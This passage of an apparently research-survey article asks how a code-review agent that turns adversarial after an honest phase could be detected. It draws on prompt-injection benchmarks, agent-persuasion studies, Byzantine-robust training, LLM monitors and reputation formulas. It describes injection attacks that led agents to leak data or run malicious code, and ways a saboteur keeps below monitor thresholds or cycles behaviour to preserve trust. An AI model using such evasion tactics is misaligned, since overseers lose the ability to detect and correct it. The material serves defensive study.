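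In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide when the attacker had no record of good conduct. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 three similar-looking hostile compliance pages. Two told the agent to update a record, and it refused both times, though one of its warnings repeated the attacker's value. The third only stated that a system's fingerprint did not match the live version. The agent accepted this and put the false finding into a report addressed to a vice-president. Three cases are few, but they show that an attacker can get a model to believe a false statement without first earning its trust.

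The server results also transfer poorly to a team, because agents normally treat a tool's output as data and a colleague's argument as an opinion, and agents A to D can compare E's argument with three others. In addition, all the server tasks involved looking things up, and none involved an irreversible action such as merging a change into a live product.

### More turns before the attack

Attacks work better late in a long conversation, as we would expect if trust builds up over time, but the reasons may have little to do with trust.

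Wei and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a personal assistant with access to its user's files and email, and hid hostile content in workspace instructions, emails and web pages. Their standard conversation had 64 turns. For eight financial cases, they also ran versions with 10, 20 and 40 turns.

| Length of the conversation | Success against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Success against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
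| 10 turns | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 20 turns | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 40 turns | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| 64 turns | 77.5% | 95.0% |

All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40 scored items better than eight cases, so the last step for each model may reflect a single item. The rise from 10 turns to 40 is more substantial, but the attacker contributed nothing to those extra turns. In the standard version, the first 45 turns are the user's ordinary work, starting with general questions and moving on to reading files and reviewing code. The hostile content arrives in turns 46 to 48, so any trust the agent had developed by then did not come from the attacker's good conduct.

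Longer conversations also contain more chances to fail. In the last 16 turns of the standard version, the agent is asked to write documents, such as email drafts and release summaries, in which it might disclose something. A 10-turn conversation has no room for 16 such requests, so the ablation changes the amount of context and probably the number of these requests too.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty to a greater degree. In its 644 test cases, an attacker works on an agent over several turns. In one type of attack, the attacker plants text in the material the agent reads, to make it carry out a harmful task alongside the user's task. Against GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 0% with no attack turns to about 80% when up to five were allowed.

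This attacker is hostile from the first turn and can rewrite its text after seeing how the agent responds, so each additional turn is another attempt. If each turn had an independent 27.5% chance of success, the attacker would succeed within five turns 80% of the time, even if the agent became no more trusting. Real attempts are not independent, because later ones build on earlier ones, but the calculation shows that the rising curve is weak evidence of growing trust.

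Jiang and colleagues also compared their multi-turn attack with a single injected message. The multi-turn attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 21.5% of the time and the single message 2.1%, while neither ever succeeded against Claude 4.5. The attacks differed in wording and strategy as well as length. The single message was a stock instruction to put the harmful task first, while the multi-turn attack used a plan tailored to the task.

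### Standing without a record

An agent may also trust a colleague because of who that colleague is. Wei and colleagues tested this with eight data-leak cases, each with five marked pieces of sensitive information. In the usual version, the workspace named the user's colleagues, and the hostile email came from an address that matched one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 pieces in that version, and 19 when the researchers replaced the names with job titles but left the hostile content unchanged.

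Recognising the sender evidently mattered a great deal. But the named colleague had not helped the agent earlier in the conversation, so the attacker relied on the colleague's position rather than on a record of good work. Rank alone did not have the same effect. In another case, a request that appeared to come from the treasurer succeeded and one from the chief financial officer failed, apparently because it was more plausible that the treasurer would ask for that information.

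A model can also trust a file more because it was already in the workspace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran malicious code without reading it when the code replaced an existing script, but when equivalent code arrived as a new file, the model read it, traced what it did and refused to run it. If agents treat one another in the same way, E would benefit from being an established member of the team even if no other agent remembered any of its reviews.

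In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) set the level of trust directly, without using a record of past conduct. One agent held sensitive information, and another needed some of it for a task. For example, a project manager needed the total payroll for a budget but not the salaries of individual employees. They set the holder's trust in the other agent at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and counted how often the holder revealed more than the task required. They collected 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, four models and three software frameworks.

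In the main framework, the share of conversations with excessive disclosure rose from 5% to 34% and then 41% for a GPT model, and from 5% to 22% and then 71% for Llama 3 8B. The rate also differed between frameworks. With a DeepSeek model at the lowest trust level, it was 12% in one and 38% in another.

No agent in this study earned its trust level, and the researchers cleared the history before every run. Part of the rise in disclosure is also built into the design, because higher trust levels instructed the holder to check requests less strictly and give more detail.

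However, many companies would deliberately create the same link between good conduct and influence. In the code-review team, every good review raises E's trust score, which gives its vote more weight, so by task 80 E's vote counts for more than a newcomer's would. E gains this influence even if A to D read its arguments as critically as ever.

### The same message, with and without a history

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, kept the persuasive message fixed and changed only what came before it. They paired each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with a copy of itself. For each question, one copy wrote a single argument against the other's default answer. The researchers then presented the same argument with no preparation, after three exchanges of friendly conversation, or under a system prompt that described an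 existing relationship.

The argument alone changed 36% to 78% of answers to contentious yes-or-no questions, depending on the model, and 23% to 61% of judgements about which of two politicians had done more good. Building trust beforehand through a friendly conversation unrelated to the question raised these rates significantly. Telling a model that it was talking to another AI had much less effect.

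This is a proper comparison, but it tests the effect of small talk rather than good work. Buyl and colleagues point out that the persuaded model could not know whether the other model had ever helped it. Many of the questions also had sensible arguments on both sides, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. The methods that raised a model's stated trust most were not the ones that made it easiest to persuade, and across methods the two measures had little correlation or a strongly negative one. Asking agents A to D how much they trust E would therefore be a poor way to find out how readily they would follow it.

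Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested something closer to an honest phase. They asked models difficult reasoning questions after six simulated peers had all given the same wrong answer. This happened either in the first round or after five rounds in which the same peers had answered correctly. The table shows how often a model got a question wrong that it had answered correctly on its own.

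| Model | No earlier rounds | After five correct rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3% | 79.4% |

A good record made five of the nine models easier to mislead and the other four harder. The five were those that had resisted best without a record. Llama 3 70B reacted most strongly. One correct round raised the rate at which it was misled from 14.7% to 33.9%, and four more rounds added about 10 points. If E's colleagues behaved like that model, E would get most of the benefit of an honest phase almost at once and would gain little by waiting until task 80.

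The history also made the prompt longer, which could cause mistakes by itself. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because models also made mistakes in a reversed condition, where the peers gave wrong answers in the earlier rounds and the right answer in the last. On average, the largest models from the five families abandoned 47.2% of the answers they had got right alone, even though their peers were now giving the same answers. The content of the history clearly affected them, whether because they distrusted the peers or because they continued a pattern of wrong answers.

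These were models from 2024, and nobody told them which earlier answers had been correct. More importantly, all six peers turned at once. When E turns alone, three other reviewers may still argue against it, and Weng and colleagues note that in experiments with people, even one dissenter greatly reduces the pressure to conform.

### When a good record is useful

When an agent cannot judge an argument on its merits, the past accuracy of whoever is making it is useful evidence. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds a procedure around this idea. Before seeing the current question, a model reads five past rounds in which four peers answered questions, and summarises how reliable each peer is. It then receives the current question, the peers' answers to it and its own summary, but not the full history.

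In the harder version of the test, one peer was always right and the other three always gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The history did not mark which answers were correct, so the model had to work that out. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, four of the five models picked out the reliable peer more than 90% of the time, and Qwen 3 8B did so 82% to 87% of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the three larger models scored at least 85% and the two small ones scored between 40% and 53%. Guessing would score 25%.

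So models can use a peer's track record well, at least when the peers are consistent. In these histories, the reliable peer was right in every past round and the others were always wrong. A second version used four real models of different strengths as peers, and their abilities did not change either.

Zhou and colleagues tested one late change in the peers' behavior. In the final round, the peer with the perfect record answered incorrectly, and a peer that had always been wrong answered correctly. The table shows accuracy on 90 MMLU-Pro questions. The first column covers models that saw the peers' current answers but not their history.

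| Model | No history | Reliable peer still right | Reliable peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 71.1% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |

A trusted peer's record of good conduct raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by about 12 points while the peer stayed honest, but lowered it by about 38 points when the peer turned adversarial. GPT-5-mini's accuracy changed the least in both cases, perhaps because it checked the peer's answer for itself.

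The test probably overstates the harm that one turned agent would do in an otherwise honest team. In the test, the only right answer came from a peer with a terrible record, whereas in such a team A to D have respectable records and could still object to E's argument. The test procedure also steers the model towards relying on reputation. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave two small models the raw history and the new question together and trained them only to answer correctly. Reversing the two peers' reliability then had little effect. On mathematics problems with full explanations, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1% for one model and to 83.8% for the other. These models had learned to judge the current explanations and largely ignore the peers' records, so a late betrayal could hardly exploit their trust, but they also gained little from knowing which peers had been reliable.

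How much an honest phase helps a deceiver therefore depends on how the receiving agent uses the deceiver's past conduct. The effect is large for some models and procedures, but a designer can reduce it by making agents independently check a trusted agent's current answer.

A more capable receiver would notice when a peer's record changes. In the late-change test, the betrayal came in the same round the model had to answer, so the model had no earlier sign of it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a peer with a good record may later fail or become compromised, and leave shifts in reliability to future research.

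Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, do vary the peers' record. Their quiz benchmark gives a model simulated peers that agreed with its answers in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of past rounds. They report that models typically lose more correct answers to their peers' influence than they gain from it. But the benchmark scatters the rounds of agreement at random, so over eight rounds, a peer at the 75% level might disagree in the second and fifth or in the last two. Only the latter pattern would suggest that the peer's behavior had changed, but the benchmark assigns both peers the same level of trust.

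## Why judging each round alone misses the change

Suppose the company audits every vote and finds that agent E has just approved a change with a security hole. Whether this means E is adversarial depends on how often honest reviewers make the same mistake. Assume that 5% of agents are adversarial and that honest agents make this mistake in 10% of rounds. Assume that adversarial agents make it in only 30%, since sabotaging every change would soon expose them.

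Among 1,000 agents, 50 are then adversarial, and 15 of those 50 make an error in any given round. Of the 950 honest agents, 95 make an error. Adversarial agents therefore make 15 of the 110 errors, or about 14%. One error nearly triples the probability that E is adversarial, from 5% to about 14%, but E is still far more likely to be an honest agent that made a mistake.

More rounds add more evidence. Under Bayes' rule, each error multiplies the odds that an agent is adversarial by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and each round without an error multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. After 20 rounds with six errors, the odds are

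(5 / 95) × 3⁶ × (0.7 / 0.9)¹⁴ ≈ 1.14

which corresponds to a probability of about 53%. None of the six errors was more suspicious than the others. Only the count was.

A company that reacted to single errors would mostly isolate honest agents. If it isolated every agent at its first error, it would lose 88% of its honest agents within 20 rounds. If it isolated agents only after a sixth error in 20 rounds, it would lose about 1% of the honest agents and catch 58% of the adversarial ones.

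The calculation assumes that the agent was adversarial in all 20 rounds. For E, those would be tasks 80 to 99, and an average that also included the 79 honest tasks would hide much of the change in its behavior. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but three errors in a row may only mean that three difficult changes came in a row.

### Corruption hidden in ordinary variation

A theorem about distributed machine learning makes the case for using history much more general. In distributed training, a central server trains one model with the help of many machines, called workers. In each round, every worker takes a random sample of the data and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that specifies how to adjust the model's parameters. Because the samples differ, even honest workers' gradients differ slightly. The server combines the gradients to update the model. Some workers may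 be Byzantine, meaning they can send anything, through malice or malfunction.

If the server simply averages the workers' messages, one worker can ruin the result by sending an enormous number. Researchers therefore replaced the average with medians and similar rules that limit the influence of extreme messages. In 2019, Baruch and colleagues published an attack that gets around these rules. The hostile workers shift their messages by less than honest messages normally vary, so no single message looks wrong. But the shifts are always in a harmful direction, and their effect builds up over many rounds.

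Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a better rule for combining one round's messages would not solve the problem. They assume that each honest worker's gradient is correct on average, independent of the others, and has a variance of at most σ². A share δ of the workers is hostile and can see everything the others compute and send whatever they like, but the same workers are hostile in every round.

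The theorem covers every rule whose output stays the same if someone shuffles the messages among the workers within each round. That includes all rules without memory, and also rules that store every past message but not who sent it. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which

expected f(x) − f(x*) ≥ c · δσ² / μ

Here f is the quantity that training is meant to minimise, x is the rule's output, x* is the best possible output, μ measures how sharply f curves upwards, and c is a fixed constant. The error grows with the share of hostile workers and with the honest variation they can hide in. The number of rounds does not appear on the right-hand side, so longer training does not remove the error.

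The proof compares two situations. In the first, all workers are honest, but the data contain a rare kind of example, and a worker that happens to draw one sends an unusual gradient. In the second, there are no such examples, and hostile workers send copies of the unusual gradient equally often. The server should use the unusual gradients in the first situation and ignore them in the second. But with probability at least one half, it receives the same collection of messages in every round of both. A rule that ignores who sent each message must then give the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one.

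In the proof, x is a single number. An ordinary gradient is μx, and an unusual one is μx − σ/√p. Unusual gradients appear with probability p = δ/6. The best x is σ√p / μ in the first situation and 0 in the second, and the bound comes from the distance between them.

The senders' names would distinguish the two situations. In the first, the unusual messages come from different workers at different times, and in the second they always come from the same minority. The same is true of code reviews. Suppose two teams of five reviewers each vote on 20 tasks, and exactly one vote is wrong on each task. In one team, the reviewers take turns being wrong, and in the other, reviewer E is wrong every time. If the company stores only the tallies, both teams have the same record of 20 four-to-one votes.

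### Two ways to use the record

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is momentum. Instead of its latest gradient g(t), each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients:

m(t) = (1 − β) g(t) + β m(t − 1)

The average covers roughly the last 1 / (1 − β) rounds, which is 10 rounds for β = 0.9 and 100 for β = 0.99. Averaging largely cancels out the honest workers' random deviations, so a shift that always points the same way stands out. The server can then apply a robust rule to the averages. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with a suitable β, the remaining error shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. Their own rule, centred clipping, takes any message that lies too far from the previous round's result and moves it closer to that result. Their guarantee for this rule holds if at most 10% of the workers are hostile.

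*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes SafeguardSGD, a method in which the server adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds and removes any worker whose sum lies too far from a typical one. The sum of an honest worker's random deviations grows like √t over t rounds, while the sum of a constant shift grows like t.

Suppose the noise in each round has a typical size of 1 and the hostile shift is 0.3, the ratio Allen-Zhu and colleagues used in their main experiments. In one round, the shift is much smaller than the noise. After 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 30, while the noise adds up to about 10. After 400 rounds, the shifts add up to 120 and the noise to about 20.

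One of their tests closely resembles agent E's case. The hostile workers behaved honestly for half a pass through the training data and then began the attack. In a plot of one honest and one hostile worker, both sums grow slowly until the attack starts, and then the hostile worker's sum climbs steeply. The honest phase gave the hostile worker little protection, because deviations in random directions mostly cancel out rather than accumulating to offset the later attack.

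In the main experiments, ten workers, four of them hostile, trained an image classifier. Without an attack, the classifier reached 91.7% accuracy. Under the hidden-shift attack, SafeguardSGD stayed at about 92%, while the rules that ignored history fell to between 21% and 33%. History mattered less against cruder attacks. When the hostile workers trained on wrong labels, one rule that ignored history, Zeno, still reached 91.7%.

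Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method, SafeguardSGD, in which the hostile workers kept their deviations just below the threshold for removal. SafeguardSGD identified none of them, but accuracy fell only to 89.3%. Tracking past conduct can therefore limit the damage even when it doesn't identify the adversary, because an adversary has to do less harm to stay below the threshold.

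### From gradients to code reviews

The reasoning behind the proof carries over to a team of language-model agents. If an adversary's bad votes look like honest mistakes, the company needs to know who cast them. The theorem itself does not apply to a team of five, because it requires at least 4(1 + ln t) hostile workers for t rounds, or 23 for 100 rounds, and E is the only hostile agent.

The remedies are also harder to apply to code reviews. Honest workers all estimate the same gradient, so a typical message is a good standard of comparison. Code reviews are texts about different changes, so they can't be compared or added up directly. The company first has to turn each review into a number, for example by auditing whether the vote was right.

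The independence assumption is also doubtful. If all five agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same flaws, and averaging does not cancel shared errors. If E always gets the hardest changes, its record will look worse than the others' even if E is honest.

The assumption that the same workers stay hostile throughout needs the most care, because an agent that turns partway through violates it by definition. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different group of workers could be hostile in each round, their lower bound would apply to all methods, including those that use history. In theory, rules without memory tolerate such changes of identity, but the hidden-shift attack still defeats them.

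In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 17 workers, eight of them hostile, and drew a new hostile group at regular intervals. Momentum with a memory of about 100 rounds failed when the group changed every 100 rounds. Momentum with a memory of about ten rounds worked well even when the group changed every 20. With a long memory, a worker's earlier conduct, good or bad, still counts after that conduct has changed.

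Their own method, DynaBRO, relies mostly on short histories. In each round, it randomly chooses how many gradients to request from every worker, usually only a few but occasionally a great many, and combines averages over different numbers of gradients. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the set of adversarial workers can change in about √T of T rounds, or about 100 in a run of 10,000, without slowing the method.

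E changes only once in 100 tasks, so the company can learn from E's record as long as it gives enough weight to the rounds after task 80. An agent whose trigger comes and goes is closer to the case Dorfman and colleagues studied, because its record mixes honest and hostile rounds throughout.

This also assumes that the company can tell the agents apart. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, so that no worker can pose as another. For language-model agents, the equivalent is a record that stays attached to an agent when someone restarts or renames it.

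### One, five and ten rounds of a quiz

Language models can also serve as the detectors. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) varied how many rounds such a detector sees. They used records of 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant, playing a 25-round trivia game. The assistant helped for the first ten rounds and worked against the team from round 11 onward. The detectors saw the chat, the players' choices and how much the people trusted each teammate, but not the questions.

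The table gives accuracy for the ten- and five-round windows, where guessing would score 50%. For single rounds, it shows what the detectors flagged.

| Detector | 10 rounds | 5 rounds | 1 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% | Nothing |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% | Nothing |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69.4% | 50.0% | Nothing |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | – | Nothing |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | – | 82.6% | All adversarial rounds and 17.8% of honest ones |

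The two strongest models did as well with five rounds as with ten. With a single round, every model without special training always judged the assistant helpful. GPT-4.1 mini did the same with five rounds, although in that condition it had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

The last row shows that a single round can contain enough signs of the adversary to detect it. After training on only 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1 mini flagged every adversarial one. The other models apparently missed these signs, which fits what Musaffar and colleagues call a benign bias. However, the tuned model had practised on the same game and the same kind of adversary, and a company facing an unknown attack would not have that advantage.

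The people in this game adjusted their trust in the assistant as they went along, so a detector given only round 18 still had data that reflected the effect of the previous 17 rounds on their trust. The paper is inconsistent about whether the detectors were also given the correct answers. It lists them among the data in one place and describes them as withheld in another.

To reduce false alarms, Musaffar and colleagues called the assistant malicious only after the tuned model had flagged several rounds. A threshold of three flagged rounds worked best, with an accuracy of about 78%. If false alarms are independent, an honest agent has an 86% chance of triggering at least one over ten rounds, but only about a 26% chance of triggering three or more.

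The same threshold would fail in the code-review team. With a false-alarm rate of 17.8%, E would collect about 14 false flags during its 79 honest tasks, and the company would almost certainly isolate it long before it turned. A count that never resets includes past flags but not their order, so it treats three flags in five tasks the same as three in 79, even though the first is much stronger evidence that an agent has turned.

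Each five-round sample came entirely from either the helpful or the adversarial part of the game, so the experiment did not test whether a detector could find the point where the agent turned adversarial.

### Benchmarks built to favour history

*A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between short and long histories. Banks usually judge a payment in context, such as how quickly it follows other payments or whether the recipient is new. Yu and colleagues applied this idea to agents that read files, browse the web and send email, using 12,000 artificial interactions generated from templates. In one type of attack, the agent reads a sensitive file in one turn and emails an outside recipient in the next. Other attacks begin with harmless web requests or move gradually from low-risk to high-risk tools.

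The table compares four detectors. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of adversarial cases found, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | What it sees | F1 | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Current turn | 0.26 | 15% |
| Keyword rule | Current turn | 0.40 | 68% |
| Text classifier | Last three turns | 0.71 | 77% |
| Model with 42 features | Interaction so far | 0.76 | 92% |

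The two text classifiers make the fairest comparison because they use the same language model to read the text. Two extra turns raised the score from 0.26 to 0.71. But Yu and colleagues call the poor result for single turns "a property of the corpus design". They deliberately spread the signs of an attack over several turns, so the test shows that history helps when it contains the evidence, but not how often real attacks are spread out this way.

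The labels also put any detector that sees only one turn at a disadvantage. Every turn of an interaction that ends in an attack is labeled adversarial, including early turns in which nothing suspicious has happened yet.

Even so, single turns contained more information than the text classifier detected. In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues trained their feature-based model on one group of features at a time. The model reached an F1 of 0.57 and stopped 62% of attacks when it used only features of the current prompt, such as its length and suspicious keywords. When it used only features that track behaviour across turns, it reached 0.76 and stopped 87%. History still helped, but the gain was much smaller than the jump from 0.26.

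The attacks last only two to four turns, which leaves little room for an honest phase. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to the problem of an agent that turns adversarial late, though its runs are also short, averaging about five steps. It uses 108 pairs of runs in which an agent works on a computer. Both runs in a pair begin with the same steps, but at a marked point one departs from the task, for example by installing a backdoor or deleting logs. The agent uses only ordinary system tools, so its individual commands look legitimate.

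He and colleagues first scored each step with nine measures, using three language models as judges. The best combination reached 73.5% on the scale where guessing gives 50%. They then had the models rate each run on whether the agent stayed within its role, pursued the assigned goal and relied on proper evidence. The ratings from each run's worst step separated the hostile runs from the honest ones with scores of 97% to 99%.

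This gap, too, comes partly from the study's design. He and colleagues labelled every step of a hostile run as hostile, including those before the onset, which are identical to steps in the honest run, so no step-level measure can tell them apart. If half of the steps in the hostile runs came before the onset, a perfect detector of bad steps would score only about 75%. Several step-level measures, including the one that scored best, also used the recent command history, so the comparison does not cleanly separate judgements with history from those without it.

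Their main experiment tested an online monitor on 248 runs of desktop, financial and clinical tasks, with about eight steps each. Before a run starts, a language model lists what the task requires. At each step, the monitor computes a deviation u(t) from the authorised role, goal and evidence, and adds it to a running total that gradually forgets the past:

s(t) = γ s(t − 1) + u(t)

The monitor raises an alarm if either the current deviation or the running total crosses its threshold. With the two larger of three language models, it detected departures after a shared honest beginning with an F1 above 93% in all three fields, and it raised no alarm in at least 95.8% of honest runs.

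A longer record was not enough by itself. He and colleagues also tested general safety judges that saw one step, three steps or the complete run. In these tests, every step seemed to fit the task, but the agent left parts unfinished, relied on weak evidence or carried on after the job was done. All three judges scored close to zero on this subtler kind of failure. The scores of the researchers' own monitor ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%, and were highest on desktop tasks, where the screen shows whether the job is finished.

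Agent E would be hard for this monitor to detect because it stays in its role as a reviewer and still appears to pursue the goal of reviewing code. The mismatch between its arguments and the code reveals the change, so the monitor would depend mainly on its evidence score. In a test on desktop tasks with one of the larger models, that score alone reached an F1 of 57.1% for detecting departures from the task, compared with 95.8% for all three scores together.

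### When one round is enough

A single act can be enough evidence to act on if honest agents almost never do it. Suppose that honest reviewers copy a secret access key to an outside address in 0.1% of rounds, and adversarial ones in 30%. If 5% of agents are adversarial, one such act by E raises the probability that E is an adversary from 5% to 94%, which is high enough for the company to act without E's last 20 votes.

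A method that relies on each worker's history can even do worse when a single round of messages can ruin the training. Karimireddy and colleagues tested SafeguardSGD with ten workers, four of them hostile. The hostile workers behaved honestly until round 2,000, then sent enormous random numbers. SafeguardSGD uses the evidence from one round to decide whom to exclude from the next, so it included the destructive messages once, and the training never recovered. Centred clipping, which keeps no record of individual workers, limited the messages in the round they arrived. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already pointed out that a server can easily add a check for messages that lie far from the majority.

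The line that made postmark-mcp copy every email is a similar case outside the laboratory. It was just as incriminating to anyone who read it, even though fifteen clean versions came before it. He et al. leave openly destructive commands out of their tests for the same reason, since existing safeguards already cover them.

How much a single round reveals also depends on the checks available. A subtle security hole looks like an honest oversight until someone writes a test that exploits it. The company can then block any change that fails the test, no matter who voted for it. Better checks therefore reduce the need to examine past rounds, but an adversary that knows about the checks will choose flaws they do not cover. For those flaws, the company must still count errors across rounds.

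When every error does harm, waiting for enough errors to count allows more harm. By the time six errors in 20 rounds have raised the suspicion against E to 53%, E has already voted for six changes with security holes.

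## How running trust scores lag behind a change

Many systems keep a single trust score for each agent and adjust it after every round, which is simpler than counting errors over the last 20 rounds. How quickly the score reacts to a change in behavior depends on the formula and, with the most common formula, on how long the agent behaved well beforehand.

To compare formulas, suppose an agent works honestly for 100 rounds and then does only harm. After each round, the company learns whether the agent's contribution was good or bad, and it isolates the agent once its trust score falls below 0.5. These assumptions favour the company, because real audits miss things and a real saboteur would not be so blatant.

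### Counting every round equally

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online marketplaces that later work has often reused. If an agent has had r good rounds and s bad ones, then

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The extra numbers amount to one imaginary good round and one imaginary bad round at the start, so a newcomer begins at 0.5.

After 100 good rounds, the score is 101/102, or 0.99. It falls below 0.5 only when bad rounds outnumber good ones, which takes 101 bad rounds. It would take 21 after 20 good rounds and 1,001 after 1,000, so each good round lets the agent do harm for one more round before its score falls below 0.5.

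Agent E, the code reviewer that turns at task 80, has completed 79 honest rounds by then and would need 80 bad ones before the company isolated it. Only 21 tasks remain, so E finishes with a score of 80/102, or 0.78, and is never isolated. A reviewer that made 21 mistakes at random over the 100 tasks would finish with the same score, because the score depends only on the number of good and bad rounds, not their order.

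If an agent never changes, the company should average all the rounds, because their order carries no information. The underlying model assumes this kind of agent, since, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out, it gives each participant a fixed probability of success. That assumption fails when an agent turns adversarial partway through the interaction.

Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would let the company isolate the agent after 11 bad rounds instead of 101. But if the agent had first behaved honestly for 1,000 rounds, the company would still need 111 bad rounds to isolate it. The score of an honest reviewer that errs in 10% of rounds would also hover around the cut-off permanently.

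Partial sabotage is even harder to catch. If the agent does harm in 60% of rounds after its 100 honest ones, the score takes about 500 rounds to fall to 0.5. If it does harm in a third of rounds, the score never falls that far. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (Kang and Wu, 2014) describes this attack in networks where users pass pieces of video to one another. A malicious user who sends one corrupted piece after every two clean ones can keep a score above 0.5 indefinitely.

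### Giving old rounds less weight

Jøsang and Ismail anticipated that participants might change, so they added a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new round, the system multiplies r and s by λ. With λ = 1 it keeps everything, and with λ = 0 only the latest round. With λ = 0.9, a round from ten rounds ago counts about 35% as much as the latest one, and r + s never exceeds 10.

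After 100 honest rounds, r is almost exactly 10 and s is 0. After k bad rounds,

r = 10 × 0.9^k and s = 10 × (1 − 0.9^k)

The score is below 0.5 when r is smaller than s, which means 0.9^k < 0.5 and takes seven bad rounds. It also takes seven after 1,000 honest rounds, so extending the honest phase no longer protects the agent.

Jøsang and Ismail show the effect of the forgetting factor with 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. With a factor of 1, meaning no forgetting, the score returns to neutral only at the fiftieth rating. With a factor of 0.9, it passes neutral after seven bad ratings. With a factor of 0, only the latest rating counts, so the score drops at once. But it can then take only two values, 2/3 after a good rating and 1/3 after a bad one, so a single honest mistake lowers it as much as a betrayal does.

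A sliding window works similarly, keeping the last n rounds at full weight and discarding the rest. With a window of ten, the agent's score falls below 0.5 after six bad rounds. Lygizou and Kalles (2025) report in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* that current trust models still rely on windows and forgetting factors to handle changes in behaviour.

The drawback is that an agent can sabotage steadily and keep its score above 0.5. Suppose it does harm in 40% of rounds. With λ = 0.9, r and s settle around 6 and 4, and the score around 0.58. If the bad rounds come at random, a cluster of them will probably push the score below 0.5 within a few dozen rounds. An agent that plans ahead can avoid such clusters by following every three good rounds with two bad ones, and its score then never drops below 0.53.

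Imperfect audits make this easier. If the company notices only half of the harmful rounds, an agent that does harm in every round looks like one that does harm in half of them, and its score hovers around the cut-off.

An agent can also regain trust quickly. Some systems keep an agent with a low score and only reduce its influence. With λ = 0.9, seven good rounds would bring its score back above 0.5, however long it had been sabotaging the team, and it could then resume the sabotage.

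Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent can always exploit four families of trust model indefinitely by choosing a suitable cycle of good and bad conduct. No single finite cycle works forever against a fifth model, AER.

Such cycles do not always let an attacker do much harm. *ReDS* (Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues, 2018) simulated networks in which computers locate files by asking one another. Some attackers misbehaved only part of the time to protect their reputations, but the scores kept their rate of attack too low to achieve much. However, that system sends each query along several routes and can compare the answers, which gives it better evidence about each participant than a company usually has about a code review.

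### Making bad rounds count for more

Another remedy is to lower the score more for a bad round than a good round raises it. DynaTrust, the defence for agent teams described earlier, does this. Suppose each bad round counts ten times:

score = (r + 1) / (r + 10s + 2)

The trust score of an agent with 100 honest rounds now falls below 0.5 after 11 bad rounds instead of 101. The lag still grows with the length of the honest phase, and after 1,000 honest rounds it is again 101 bad rounds.

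The faster reaction can also isolate honest agents that make mistakes. A reviewer that errs in 10% of rounds has nine good rounds for every bad one, so its score settles near 9 / (9 + 10), or 0.47. The company would isolate it even if it never turned adversarial. Only reviewers that err in fewer than one round in 11 settle above the cut-off.

Kang and Wu make the penalty exponential. If c is the number of clean pieces a user has sent and p the number of corrupted ones, their score for direct experience is

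score = e^(−ρp) × c / (c + η)

where ρ and η are constants. They prove that the score resists alternating attacks if ρ is larger than ln(1 + 1/η). With η = 10 and ρ = 0.1, for example, 100 clean pieces give a score of 0.91, and six corrupted pieces bring it below 0.5.

This suits a network in which an honest computer hardly ever sends corrupted data, but it would work poorly for code review. With the same constants, a reviewer that errs in 10% of rounds would never score much above 0.54, and it would drop below 0.5 after about 50 rounds because the exponential factor can only shrink as errors accumulate. Kang and Wu reduce this effect by making old experiences lose weight over time, with good ones losing it faster than bad ones.

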